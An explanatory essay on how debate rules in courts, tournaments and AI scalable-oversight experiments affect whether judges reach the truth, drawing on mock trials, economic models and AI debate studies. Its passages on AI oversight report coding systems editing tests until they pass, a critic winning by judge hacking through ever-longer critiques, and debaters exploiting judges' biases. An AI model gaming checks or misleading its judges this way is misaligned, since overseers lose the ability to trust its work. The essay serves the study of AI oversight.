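# How the procedural rules of adversarial debate affect whether judges reach the truth

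## What debate rules are and how their effect on truth is measured

An adversarial debate is a procedure for settling a question in which two sides argue for opposite answers and a judge, who usually knows less than either side, decides between them. Courts use it, students compete at it, and since 2018 AI researchers have studied it as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The judge may be a juror, a tournament adjudicator, a human overseer or a weaker AI model. The rules of a debate set who speaks, in what order and for how long, who may reply, interrupt or ask questions, and what the judge may do besides listen. AI researchers call a set of these rules a protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) counts both the limits on the debaters and the judge's instructions for weighing what they say as part of the protocol.

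### One dispute in four settings

Suppose a warehouse burns down, and the question is whether the owner set the fire or faulty wiring caused it.

In an American federal court, the government argues that the fire was arson, the defence blames the wiring, and a jury usually decides. Most of what the jurors learn comes from witnesses. The government calls a fire investigator and questions her, then the defence cross-examines her, and the jury may weigh her answers to both. Under *Rule 611. Mode and Order of Examining Witnesses and Presenting Evidence*, cross-examination should keep to the subjects of the first examination and the witness's credibility, and the presiding judge controls the questioning to make it "effective for determining the truth". The presiding judge may also call witnesses and question anyone on the stand, according to the National Institute of Justice. At the end, the government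 argues, the defence argues, and the government rebuts, in the order set by *Rule 29.1. Closing Argument* (2015) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure.

University debaters rarely argue about a single past event, since their motions mostly concern policies and principles, but a tournament could set the motion "This House Believes That the owner set the fire". *An Overview and Comparison of Contemporary Debate Formats*, by Aktar, Üzelgün and colleagues, describes how the debate would run in the British Parliamentary format. Four teams of two, two teams on each side, would have fifteen minutes to prepare. They would then give eight seven-minute speeches, alternating between the sides, with no witnesses. During the middle five minutes of a speech, an opponent may stand and offer a point of information, an interjection of up to fifteen seconds, which the speaker may refuse. The judges rank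 the four teams on how persuasive they were within the rules. Flynn's *Debating Tutorial Handouts* adds the important convention that an unchallenged argument stands. If the side blaming the wiring doesn't answer an argument about the owner's new insurance policy, that argument counts against them.

In American policy debate, two teams of two argue one resolution for a whole season, using large amounts of researched evidence. The first four speeches last eight minutes each, and after each one an opponent cross-examines the speaker for three minutes. Four five-minute rebuttals follow, in which speakers answer the other side and extend their own case but generally may not start new arguments. The arson side, as the affirmative, speaks first and last. The wiring side gives the last long speech and the first rebuttal back to back, so the arson side then has five minutes to answer thirteen minutes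 of argument. Debaters cope with this time pressure by talking extremely fast, a practice known as spreading, and judges need training to follow them.

In an AI debate, two language models, often copies of the same one, write short arguments for a judge, who is a person or a weaker model. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a typical format of three rounds. Each side takes one turn per round, with at most 150 words a turn, so the whole transcript is about as long as one British Parliamentary speech. The debate is simultaneous, meaning that neither model sees the other's turn until both have finished. In a sequential debate, the second speaker sees the first speaker's turn from the same round before replying. The debaters had read a story that the judge had not, and software marked which of their quotations appeared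 in it. In one version, the judge could ask questions between rounds.

Other AI debates start from a single proposed answer. One model gives an answer, such as "arson", with its reasons, and a second model, the critic, assesses or attacks that answer. The first model may then get a rebuttal. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used this format for mathematics problems.

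With the same evidence, the arson side speaks last in federal court and in policy debate, the wiring side speaks last in British Parliamentary debate, and neither side speaks last in a simultaneous AI debate.

### Why AI researchers want debate

Developers train AI systems by rewarding good outputs, so a person or program must be able to recognise them. A program can check a sum with a known answer, but work with many requirements is much harder to check, and AI systems exploit gaps in the checks. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives the example of coding systems that edit the tests until they pass instead of fixing the software. Some work is also beyond what human supervisors can check. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight.

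Debate lets a supervisor judge an AI agent's answer with help from an opposing agent. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the idea in *AI safety via debate*. Two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making statements, and then a human picks the winner. Each agent tries only to win. In one example, the question is where someone should go on holiday. One agent answers Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The first agent points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might have been wrong if the debate had stopped at any of these points, but did not need to know anything about passports beforehand. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a champion's move is good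 but can count the score after two champions have finished the game. They also give a complexity-theory argument that ideal debaters could let a limited judge settle questions far too hard to check directly.

The central claim of "AI Safety via Debate" is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper treats whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question, and its own small experiment shows how much the answer can depend on a rule. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels the debaters revealed, which they did one at a time in turn, four in all. They could not lie about a pixel, though the dishonest debater could pick misleading ones. When the dishonest debater won on any wrong guess by the judge, the honest debater won 59.7% of the time. With the same judge and number of pixels, the honest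 debater won 85.2% of the time when the dishonest one had to name its false digit in advance and stick to it.

Debate rules can also let the wrong side win. In early training runs, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues set no word limit on the critic. Its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, including those where the answer it attacked was right, because the weak judge was biased toward longer critiques. Researchers call this judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right.

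Some direct evidence for the claim comes from language models. In a tournament among twenty debaters, Khan and colleagues found that models persuaded the judge more often when defending the correct answer, and that the more persuasive models gained more from defending it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found an advantage for the correct side over a wider range of tasks, but no clear sign that it grew with the debaters' skill. Whether the advantage grows with skill is the question that matters for supervising much stronger systems, and it looks unsettled.

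### Accuracy, bias and discrimination

The most obvious measure of whether a rule helps or hurts is judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the answer that the experimenters know to be correct, though it can leave out a lot. Suppose that in each of 100 debates, one side defends a proposed answer and a critic attacks it. The answer is correct in 50 debates and wrong in the other 50, and a coin toss decides who speaks last. Three imaginary judges might perform as follows.

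| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Correct answers rejected (false negatives) | Wrong answers accepted (false positives) | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always sides with the last speaker | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Lenient | 49 | 1 | 19 | 31 | 80% |
| Even-handed | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 80% |

The judge in the top row is biased and always picks the debater who speaks last, whichever side is right. Because a coin toss decides the order, the honest debater (the one with the correct answer) speaks last half the time, so the judge's accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. If the honest debater always spoke last, the same judge would score 100%. To control for this kind of bias, Khan and colleagues showed each debate to their AI judges twice, with the order swapped, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues randomised which answer came first.

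The lenient judge and the even-handed judge are equally accurate but make different mistakes. A false positive is a wrong answer accepted, and a false negative is a correct answer rejected. Nearly all of the lenient judge's errors are false positives. The two judges have equal discrimination, which is the ability to tell correct sides from incorrect ones, as distinct from a tendency to favor one verdict. A simple measure of discrimination is the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. It is 60 points for both the lenient judge (98% minus 38%) and the even-handed judge (80% minus 20%), and zero for the judge who follows the last speaker.

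Accuracy stops tracking discrimination once the mix of answers changes. Suppose the AI system is usually right, so that 90 of the 100 answers are correct. The even-handed judge still scores 80%. The lenient judge rises to about 94%, and a judge who accepts everything without reading a word scores 90%. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, avoid accuracy for this reason, since it would reward judges who default to one verdict. They score judges separately on correct and incorrect answers and average the two. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines all four cells of a table like the one above. With TP and TN for answers rightly accepted and rightly rejected, and FP and FN for the two kinds of error, it is

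(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

The measure runs from −1 to 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth gets 0. In the table, the last-speaker judge gets 0, the lenient judge 0.64 and the even-handed judge 0.60.

Which error is worse depends on how the verdict is used. In the arson trial, a false positive convicts an owner when faulty wiring caused the fire. Elasky and colleagues argue that in AI training, a false positive teaches the model that flawed reasoning is rewarded, whereas a false negative only withholds a reward the model had earned. On that view, the lenient judge is worse for training than the other judge, even though both are equally accurate.

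Bias can also come from style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) created AI debates about detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a weakness in human judgment, using padding, jargon, fallacious reasoning, or an early framing meant to anchor judges' views. The rewritten side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect, so the experimenters could separate the effect of style from the effect of truth. Across 369 people, each judging one debate, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), though none of the four styles had a statistically significant effect by itself. The figure probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least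 one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other. Such a bias may barely change average accuracy if honest and dishonest debaters exploit it equally often, but a debater could learn to exploit it during training.

### What each kind of evidence can show

In a typical mock trial, researchers show a case to volunteers who act as jurors, vary one feature of the procedure and compare the verdicts. Often the case is invented, with evidence pointing both ways and no underlying truth about what happened. If more jurors convict when the prosecution speaks last, the order has biased them, but no one can say which jurors were wrong. *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* (Crombag, 2003) describes the best-known series of such experiments, in which John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and their co-workers compared procedures ranging from adversarial to inquisitorial, where an official leads the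 inquiry. They claimed that adversarial procedure was better both at establishing facts and at countering bias, and reported that their subjects invariably preferred it. Mock trials can support the claim about bias quite directly, but supporting the claim about facts requires cases whose facts are known, and a preference for a procedure is not evidence of its accuracy.

Tournament debates can show whether the motions or the format favour one side. Organisers assign sides without regard to what the speakers think, so over many rounds the two sides should be about equally able. If the opposition still wins 55% of the time, something in the motions or the format favours it. That win rate is evidence of unfairness, but it can't be used to count judges' errors, because a motion about what a government ought to do has no known correct answer to compare with the decision. Tournaments also don't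 always punish falsehood. Flynn advises speakers who lack a fact to try making one up, which may fail if an opponent knows the subject but otherwise works very well.

In AI debate experiments, researchers can count judges' errors because they choose questions with known answers and assign one debater to each answer. But judges' accuracy after a debate shows little about the debate's effect unless it is compared with their accuracy without one. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one, a gain of 28 points. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, report only 57.6% accuracy after a debate, but they had arranged for about half their judges to start with a false belief about the topic. The same judges had scored 41.3% beforehand, so they gained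 16 points.

The larger gain also came from a setting with an information gap, where the debaters had read the story and the judge had not. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that most of the positive findings on debate come from settings like this, where the experimenters create the gap by hiding the source from the judge. A judge with no access to a text will gain from hearing it quoted, but that is a weaker result than a judge following an argument they could not have made themselves. When Kenton, Siegel and colleagues removed the gap in their 2024 experiments, judges weaker than the debaters did little or no better with a debate than when answering alone.

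Experiments may also make debate look better than it is, because developers tune most language models to be honest, and a model prompted to argue for a wrong answer may argue less persuasively than it could. Experimenters assign sides because they need to know which debater is dishonest. In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, neither agent has to lie, because both may argue for the same answer.

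### Accuracy or incentive

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that judge accuracy is the wrong target if the aim is to train honest systems. Their counterexample is a protocol they call OpenTrust, in which an AI picks an answer and the judge believes it. The model they tried picked the correct answer to more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so the judge would be just as accurate without supervising the AI at all. Something close to this happened in the 2024 experiments by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues. When a single AI adviser chose which answer to argue for, judges found it equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong.

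What matters for training, on this argument, is how much more an agent earns by telling the truth than by lying. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues run a protocol twice, once with the agent arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one, and record how strongly the judge believes it each time. The agent score difference is

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false),

where p(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the agent has argued for it, and p(false) the probability the judge gives to the false answer after the agent has argued for that. If the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. The two numbers need not add up to one, since they come from separate runs. Under OpenTrust both are 1 and the difference is zero, which is the right verdict on a protocol that pays liars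 and truth-tellers alike.

When identical debaters argue simultaneously, the two runs are the same, because the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater counts as "the agent". A judge who gives the truth a probability of 0.8 must give the lie 0.2, and the difference between their natural logarithms is about 1.39. The new metric therefore rises with the judge's confidence in the truth, so the older accuracy figures remain a fair guide to incentives in simultaneous debates. They are a poor guide for a lone adviser, and for a sequential debate one would have to check what happens when the honest and dishonest debaters swap places.

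The case for the metric seems strong when verdicts will be used as rewards, but weaker for a jury, which is deciding a single arson case and isn't trying to shape the incentives of future arsonists. Like the accuracy figures, the metric depends on models being able to imitate dishonesty well when told to. It is also an average, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases as well, since a single piece of malicious code that gets past the judge could do more harm than many honest answers make up for.

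## Two opposed advocates or a single presenter

The most basic rule of an adversarial debate gives each answer its own advocate. The alternative is a single presenter, who may be neutral and set out both sides, or partisan and argue for one answer unopposed. Legal researchers have mostly compared two advocates with a neutral presenter, while AI researchers have mostly compared them with a partisan one. Judges could reach the truth more often with two advocates than with a partisan presenter, but no more often than with a neutral one, so results from one field don't carry over directly to the other.

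### Prior bias and the second advocate

For the best-known legal experiment, in 1972, John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind wrote fifty short statements about a man prosecuted for responding to an assault with force in a tavern brawl. Half of the statements suggested that he had acted in lawful self-defence, and half suggested the opposite. College students acted as judges. The experimenters first biased half of the students by reading them other cases in which such conduct had mostly been unlawful. All the judges then heard the same fifty statements, grouped by side, either from one presenter or from two presenters at tables marked "prosecution" and "defense", who presented twenty-five each.

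Among the unbiased judges, the number of presenters made no statistically significant difference to the verdicts. The biased judges found the man guilty more often when one presenter read everything. The difference was largest halfway through, when the judges had heard only the incriminating statements. The side that came last also had more influence, whatever the number of presenters. Diamond and Zeisel, who reviewed this research in 1977, suggest that judges expect advocates to slant their material and discount it, but accept what a neutral presenter tells them less critically. That would explain the halfway result, since a judge who has just heard from a prosecutor knows that a defender is still to come.

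The experiment shows that a second advocate can weaken a bias, but like many mock trials it had no known correct verdict. The legal scholar Damaska, in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, objects that the judges who followed their bias may have been right. A procedure that counteracts an expectation of guilt should reduce false convictions, but it may increase false acquittals by as much or more. He also points out that the evidence was exactly balanced. A small influence can decide such a case, and the number of presenters might have mattered much less if forty of the fifty statements had pointed the same way.

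Damaska also complains that the experimenters "promised one thing and delivered another". They described the single presenter as a model of non-adversarial procedure, but in continental European courts the judge does most of the questioning. She studies the case file beforehand, asks each witness for a full account and follows up on anything unclear. In the experiment, both groups of judges listened to statements that they apparently had to accept as true. To Damaska, this looked more like two ways of delivering a closing argument than two ways of finding facts. Diamond and Zeisel similarly call some versions of inquisitorial procedure in the wider research programme "only parodies of the real world". In practice, European lawyers propose evidence, put their own questions to witnesses and argue against each other. Diamond and Zeisel also doubt that college students can stand in for the general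 public, especially in the studies of which procedure people find fair.

Damaska proposed a better test. Experimenters would film a staged crime and list everything a viewer could observe in it. People who had watched the film would then testify, either before a judge who questioned them herself or before a silent judge while two lawyers examined them. The experimenters could check the judge's findings against the list. AI debate experiments are similar, with a written story in place of the film, but they rarely include anything like the judge who does the questioning herself.

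Thibaut and Walker, the best-known defenders of adversarial procedure, later limited their case for it. Sevier (2020), in *A \[Relational\] Theory of Procedure*, recounts their 1978 theory, which separates disputes about what is true from disputes about who should get what. They recommended inquisitorial procedure for purely scientific disputes and adversarial procedure for legal cases, which they regarded as conflicts of interest. By that standard, most questions in AI debate experiments belong with the scientific disputes, so Thibaut and Walker would not have recommended adversarial procedure for them.

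### Who searches harder

Advocates may also affect which facts anyone finds. A common argument for adversarial procedure is that two partisans will find more facts than two neutral investigators. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested this with 104 first-year law students, who played attorneys in another version of the tavern case. The students bought facts from the experimenters with points they wanted to keep, and each additional fact cost more points than the last. Partisan students each represented one of the fighters and expected to earn more if he won. Neutral students were told to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible". Each student also learned whether the other attorney was partisan or neutral. The experimenters controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student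 found favoured that student's side.

Partisans searched harder than neutral students only when the facts went against them. When just a quarter of the facts they found were favourable, partisans bought about 26 on average, compared with about 20 for neutral students in the same position. When half or more were favourable, the two groups did not differ significantly. Even so, pairs of attorneys gave the judge about the same number of different facts whether both were partisan, both were neutral or there was one of each.

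Neutral students passed on facts for each side in roughly the proportions they had found, while partisans left out almost everything that hurt their own side.

| Facts found, for and against one side | Passed on by two neutral attorneys | Passed on by a partisan for that side and a neutral attorney | Passed on by two partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | about 50–50 | 60–40 | about 50–50 |
| 25–75 | 25–75 | about 33–67 | about 36–64 |

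Two partisans made a lopsided case look closer than it was, because the one with the weaker case had searched for more support. Lind and colleagues suggest this could help when the first facts to turn up are unrepresentative, since the weaker side's extra effort helps correct the picture. But if those facts are representative, the extra effort leads the judge to underestimate the stronger side. The experiment can't show which happens more often, because the experimenters set the proportions.

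When a partisan attorney faced a neutral one, the evidence presented to the judge tilted toward the partisan's side in every condition. Even when the facts already favoured that side 75–25, they reached the judge as 88–12. This seems a good reason to be wary of formats in which one answer has a committed advocate and the other has only a neutral reviewer.

The finding about effort may not hold outside the laboratory. Diamond and Zeisel point out that each student had only one case, whereas an overworked public defender with an unpromising case may turn to a more winnable one or try to negotiate a plea. This objection has less force for AI debate, since an AI debater has no other clients. But AI debates can make a lopsided case look close simply because both sides usually get the same number of words. In the debates that Khan and colleagues ran, a debater with one misleading sentence to quote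 had as much space as an opponent who could quote the rest of the story.

### Why opponents might reveal everything

Economists have a more general argument for two advocates. Suppose that the owner of the burnt warehouse and his insurer both know every relevant fact. Each can withhold facts, but neither can forge them. The owner hides the new insurance policy because it hurts his case, and the insurer produces it for the same reason. The insurer hides an electrician's warning about the wiring, and the owner produces that. Each side wants to show whatever the other wants to hide, so the judge sees everything that matters, even though both parties are entirely selfish.

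Paul Milgrom and John Roberts published a formal version of this argument in 1986. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth*, summarise the result as showing that even an unsophisticated decision maker will reach a fully informed decision if the litigants' interests are sufficiently opposed. A single interested party can also end up revealing everything, but only to a shrewd audience. Suppose that bakeries can choose whether to publish the calories in their croissants. The bakery whose croissants have the fewest calories will publish. Customers who notice the other bakeries' silence will assume that their croissants have more calories than average, so the bakery with the next fewest publishes too, and so on until only the bakery with the most has nothing to gain. Customers who don't think about why a bakery is silent will be fooled, unless an opponent tells them what it left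 out.

The argument needs several assumptions, and each can fail in a real debate.

The facts must be verifiable. Jin, Luca and Martin state this condition for firms, along with low disclosure costs. If the owner can invent a second electrician and the judge can't tell, the insurer's denial is another unsupported claim. The quotation-checking software in Khan and colleagues' debates partly met the condition, since judges had instructions to trust only verified quotations.

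Disclosure must also use few of a party's resources. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when revealing verifiable information uses up resources, one party may reveal less because another is revealing more, and adding a party can leave the judge worse off. A strict word limit might put AI debaters in this position, since every fact takes up space they could have used for something else.

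Two opposed parties can be relied on to disclose a fact only if their interests conflict over it. Damaska observes that both sides in a trial may prefer to leave something out. If the insurer sold the owner an illegal policy, for example, the court may never hear about it. Full disclosure seems more likely when the conflict is complete. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, Ravindran and Cui (2020) study parties whose gains and losses over what the judge learns always cancel out. These parties choose what evidence to generate, rather than which known facts to disclose. Ravindran and Cui find that most such conflicts lead to full revelation. AI debates are usually zero-sum by design, because one debater wins exactly when the other loses.

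Finally, someone with a reason to disclose a fact must know it. Economic models differ on how much the parties' better knowledge is worth. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, weigh it against the neutrality of an investigating judge. In their model, the adversarial court hears the single most favourable piece of evidence from each party, and the inquisitor averages a sample. If five pieces of evidence score 8, 2, 1, −1 and −4, with positive numbers pointing to arson, the average is 1.2. A court that hears only the two extremes and averages them gets 2. If the 8 was a fluke and should have been 3, the inquisitor's average falls to 0.2, but the adversarial court's figure falls to −0.5, which points away from arson. The adversarial court is more exposed to odd pieces of evidence, but its parties know better where to look, and Kobayashi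 and Froeb find that neither system is better in general. In Shin's model, in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, adversarial procedure is strictly better even when the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the two parties.

### Hidden facts in the laboratory

*An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2010) tested how well the two systems uncover hidden facts. Inquisitorial procedure was better at revealing a decisive fact that was private to one party, but adversarial procedure was better when the parties' information was correlated, so that the other side had some clue to what its opponent was hiding. This is roughly what the economic argument predicts. The insurer can expose the electrician's warning only if it has some idea that the warning exists. If it has none, a judge who can ask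 questions may be more useful than an opponent who doesn't know what to ask.

A companion paper, *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding* (Block and Parker, 2000), looked at cases where the decisive facts stayed hidden. Shin had predicted that decision makers in the two systems would respond to this in systematically different ways. The participants didn't reason as Shin's model supposes, but those in the adversarial version were more inclined to split the money at stake equally. An equal split may be a sensible compromise between litigants, but it's less useful when one answer is right and the other is wrong.

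Boudreau and McCubbins dropped the assumption that facts are verifiable. They gave people maths problems with two possible answers, paid them 50 cents for a correct choice and charged them 50 cents for a wrong one. For each problem, two other participants saw the correct answer and announced "a" or "b". One of the "experts" benefited if the listeners chose correctly, the other had conflicting interests, and the listeners did not know which was which. Both experts could lie freely. In theory, listeners should have ignored them, but they did better than a control group without experts. The improvement came from the problems on which both experts told the truth. Listeners seem to have assumed, mostly correctly, that two experts who agreed must be right.

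That rule doesn't help in a debate where the sides always disagree, but another version of the experiment covered this case. When the experts could exchange reasons, listeners always heard conflicting answers, yet their decisions improved further. The experts were no more honest than before, so the reasons must have helped. Penalties for lying and a threat of verification also often brought larger gains. Because the control group had no expert, these figures measure the benefit of two informed opponents over none, but not how much the second one added.

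### AI debate against a lone adviser

AI researchers usually include a single expert for comparison. In consultancy, a format Khan and colleagues adopted from Michael and colleagues (2023), one AI consultant argues for an assigned answer while the judge asks it questions. Khan and colleagues had each consultant argue for the correct answer in one run and the incorrect answer in another. Each consultant had 300 words per round, twice a debater's limit, so the judge received the same amount of argument in both formats.

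| Judge's accuracy | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Debate raised human judges' accuracy by 28 points, and a single consultant raised it by 18, even though the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. The judges could question the consultant, and perhaps they noticed when its quotations didn't support its answer. AI judges gained much less from a consultant, and most of their improvement came when a second advocate was added. Human judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after a debate than after hearing from a consultant.

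Khan and colleagues made AI models more persuasive by generating several versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model predicted the judge would like best. Judges became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants, because the selection helped consultants with the wrong answer more than those with the right one. If this pattern is general, training a lone adviser to please its judge carries a danger that training two opponents may not. However, the experiments used models from 2023 and early 2024, and the experimenters chose among finished arguments rather than training the models to win.

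In the same year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues compared the formats on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In some, as in the reading task, only the advisers could see the text. In the others, which included mathematics, programming, logic and science, the judge saw everything the advisers saw but was often a weaker model. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but when judges saw everything, debate gave them little or no advantage over answering alone. When judges couldn't see the text, debate did no better than giving it to them.

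This makes debate's advantage over consultancy less impressive, because on the tasks without a gap, much of the difference must have come from consultants misleading judges who would have done better alone.

The gain may have shrunk because the debaters had no facts left to disclose to a judge who already had the whole mathematics problem. When only the debaters have read a story, each can quote whatever the other left out, which is the sort of disclosure that Milgrom and Roberts describe. In mathematics, the judge has to follow the reasoning, and an opponent's objection may be as hard to assess as the mistake it identifies. Kenton and colleagues also suggest that judging a debate may be an unfamiliar task for models, because developers mostly train them to answer questions directly. If so, training the judges could recover some of the gain. Elasky and colleagues reported in 2026 that debate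 can help weak judges reward stronger models.

### What happens when the adviser can choose

Consultancy is an unusually weak baseline for debate. Experimenters assign the consultant's answer by a coin toss or run both versions, so a judge who always trusts the consultant is right half the time. If the consultant were free to give its own view, as in the OpenTrust protocol, the same judge would be right as often as the consultant. The assigned version is meant as a worst case for ordinary human feedback, in which an AI system can convince people of false answers as easily as true ones. Comparing it with debate also changes two things at once, because debate adds an opponent and guarantees that somebody argues for the correct answer, whereas in half of consultancies nobody does.

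The single presenter in the tavern experiment was very different from this, since it read out the evidence for both sides. A closer AI equivalent would be a model instructed to give the strongest evidence for each answer, with no stake in the outcome. If that model helped judges as much as two debaters did, the benefit would come from hearing both cases, and the contest would add little. The tavern result suggests that a second advocate might still help judges who start with a strong bias.

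Kenton and colleagues did make the comparison fairer in another way, by letting the adviser choose its answer. In open consultancy, a single adviser argues for the answer it picks. In open debate, one debater defends the answer the model would have given on its own, and an opponent defends the alternative. Judges in open consultancy found the adviser equally convincing when it was right and when it was wrong. Judges in open debate followed the model's choice less often, which made them slightly less accurate than in open consultancy when the choice was right and much more accurate when it was wrong.

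Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the adviser is right. Suppose that judges in open consultancy accept 90% of the adviser's answers, whether right or wrong, while judges in open debate accept 85% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. These figures are invented but follow the pattern Kenton and colleagues found. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, judges are about 82% accurate in both formats. If it is right 60% of the time, they are 58% accurate in open consultancy and 71% accurate in open debate. The difference matters for training even with the better adviser, because open consultancy would reward 90% of its mistakes and open debate only 50%. An opponent should be more useful on hard questions, where supervisors most need help and AI systems are more often wrong.

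### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges in the reading task have no reason to prefer either answer in advance, but people judging public controversies often do, as did the biased students in the tavern experiment. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) studied judges with prior beliefs. They recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and had them assess factual claims with the help of either two opposing AI advisers (debate) or one (consultancy). Judges were more accurate after debate. The gain was larger for people with mainstream views, but debate also helped sceptics who had started out wrong.

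Here the verdicts could be compared with a correct answer, which Damaska found missing from the tavern experiment. The result also fits Carro and colleagues' finding that human judges who begin with a false belief can correct it during a debate. But the gain was smaller among sceptics. A second advocate seems to reduce the influence of a prior belief without removing it, and the people who most need correcting may benefit least.

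### Who holds the information

The legal and AI findings are easier to reconcile when we consider who knows which facts. Khan and colleagues' debaters had read the same story, so neither had private facts and each could expose whatever the other left out. This favours debate even more than the similar condition under which Block and colleagues found adversarial procedure superior, and software that verified quotations helped further. In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics and logic tasks, the judge had all the facts too, so the debaters had much less to contribute.

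Neither set of AI experiments covers the case in which one debater knows something that nobody else does, though this could easily happen in practice. Suppose that an AI agent spends a day working on a company's software and then claims that all its tests passed. A critic that sees only the final report doesn't know what the agent left out, like an insurer who has never heard of the electrician's warning. Using a copy of the same model as the critic would not help, because the copy would have the same skills but no record of what the agent did. The evidence from Block and colleagues suggests that an investigator who can ask for the records would be more useful here than an opponent who can only argue. Giving the critic the agent's full logs would turn the private facts into shared ones and make the case for a debate much stronger.

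## Speaking order and the last word

One advocate usually has to speak last, even when both know the same facts. American and German criminal courts let opposite sides do so. An American federal trial ends with the prosecution's rebuttal. The German code of criminal procedure guarantees that the "defendant has the last word", and German courts have extended this right to defence lawyers. If the prosecutor replies to the defence's closing argument, only the defence lawyer may speak again.

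Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, trace the German rule to an intuition that whatever judges hear last influences them most. Psychologists call this a recency effect, and they call the extra influence of whatever comes first a primacy effect. Spottswood (2015) points out in *Ordering Proof* that American prosecutors could benefit from both, since they speak first as well as last.

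Both effects are errors by the standard of probability theory. Suppose a judge is deciding whether the warehouse owner set the fire, and hears about his new insurance policy and the electrician's warning. If she updates her belief correctly on each, she reaches the same probability whichever she hears first.

### How the last item can count for more

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, from 1992, explains how recency can arise even in a judge who forgets nothing. The judge holds a belief between 0 and 1 and revises it after each item of evidence. An item in favour of the claim closes part of the gap between her belief and 1, and an item against it closes part of the gap between her belief and 0. In a simple form of the model,

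new belief = old belief + r × s × (1 − old belief) for an item in favour,

new belief = old belief − r × s × old belief for an item against.

Here s is the strength of the item, from 0 to 1, and r is the adjustment rate, which measures how readily the judge changes her mind. The full model allows different rates for the two kinds of item.

Suppose the judge's belief starts at 0.5, her adjustment rate is 0.5, and each side has one item of full strength. If she hears the item in favour first, her belief rises to 0.75, and the item against then halves it to 0.375. In the other order, her belief falls to 0.25 and then rises by half of the remaining distance to 1, to 0.625. The evidence is the same, but she ends up on the side of whoever spoke last. This happens because the first item moves her belief away from the second speaker's position, so the second item changes her belief by a larger amount.

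If the judge's rate is the same for both kinds of item, the gap between the two results is r² multiplied by the strengths of the two items, whatever the judge believed at the start. A stubborn judge with a rate of 0.2 would show a gap of only 0.04 for two full-strength items. Alternating the evidence doesn't remove the effect. If the sides take turns presenting two full-strength items each, the judge with a rate of 0.5 ends at about 0.34 or 0.66, a slightly wider gap than with one item each.

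The calculation assumes that the judge revises her belief after every item. In the model, a judge who waits until the end adjusts once for all the items together, so two items that cancel out leave her at 0.5 in either order. Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025), in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, report that Hogarth and Einhorn reached a matching conclusion from earlier experiments, in which step-by-step judging seemed to give later items more weight.

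### Mock trials in reverse

Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli tested the order of evidence in a mock trial in 1972. They varied which side went first and whether each side began with its strongest evidence or built up to it. Engel and colleagues count a significant recency effect in three of the four conditions. The effect could be large. When the prosecution opened with its strongest evidence and the defence finished with its own, participants rated the defendant's conduct at 6.77 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher numbers meant more clearly lawful. When the experimenters reversed the order, the rating fell to 3.5.

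Spottswood thinks the design made a recency effect likely. Participants heard a list of isolated facts with no story or summary to help them remember, rated the conduct as they went along, and gave their final rating immediately afterward. Like many mock trials, the case also had no known correct verdict.

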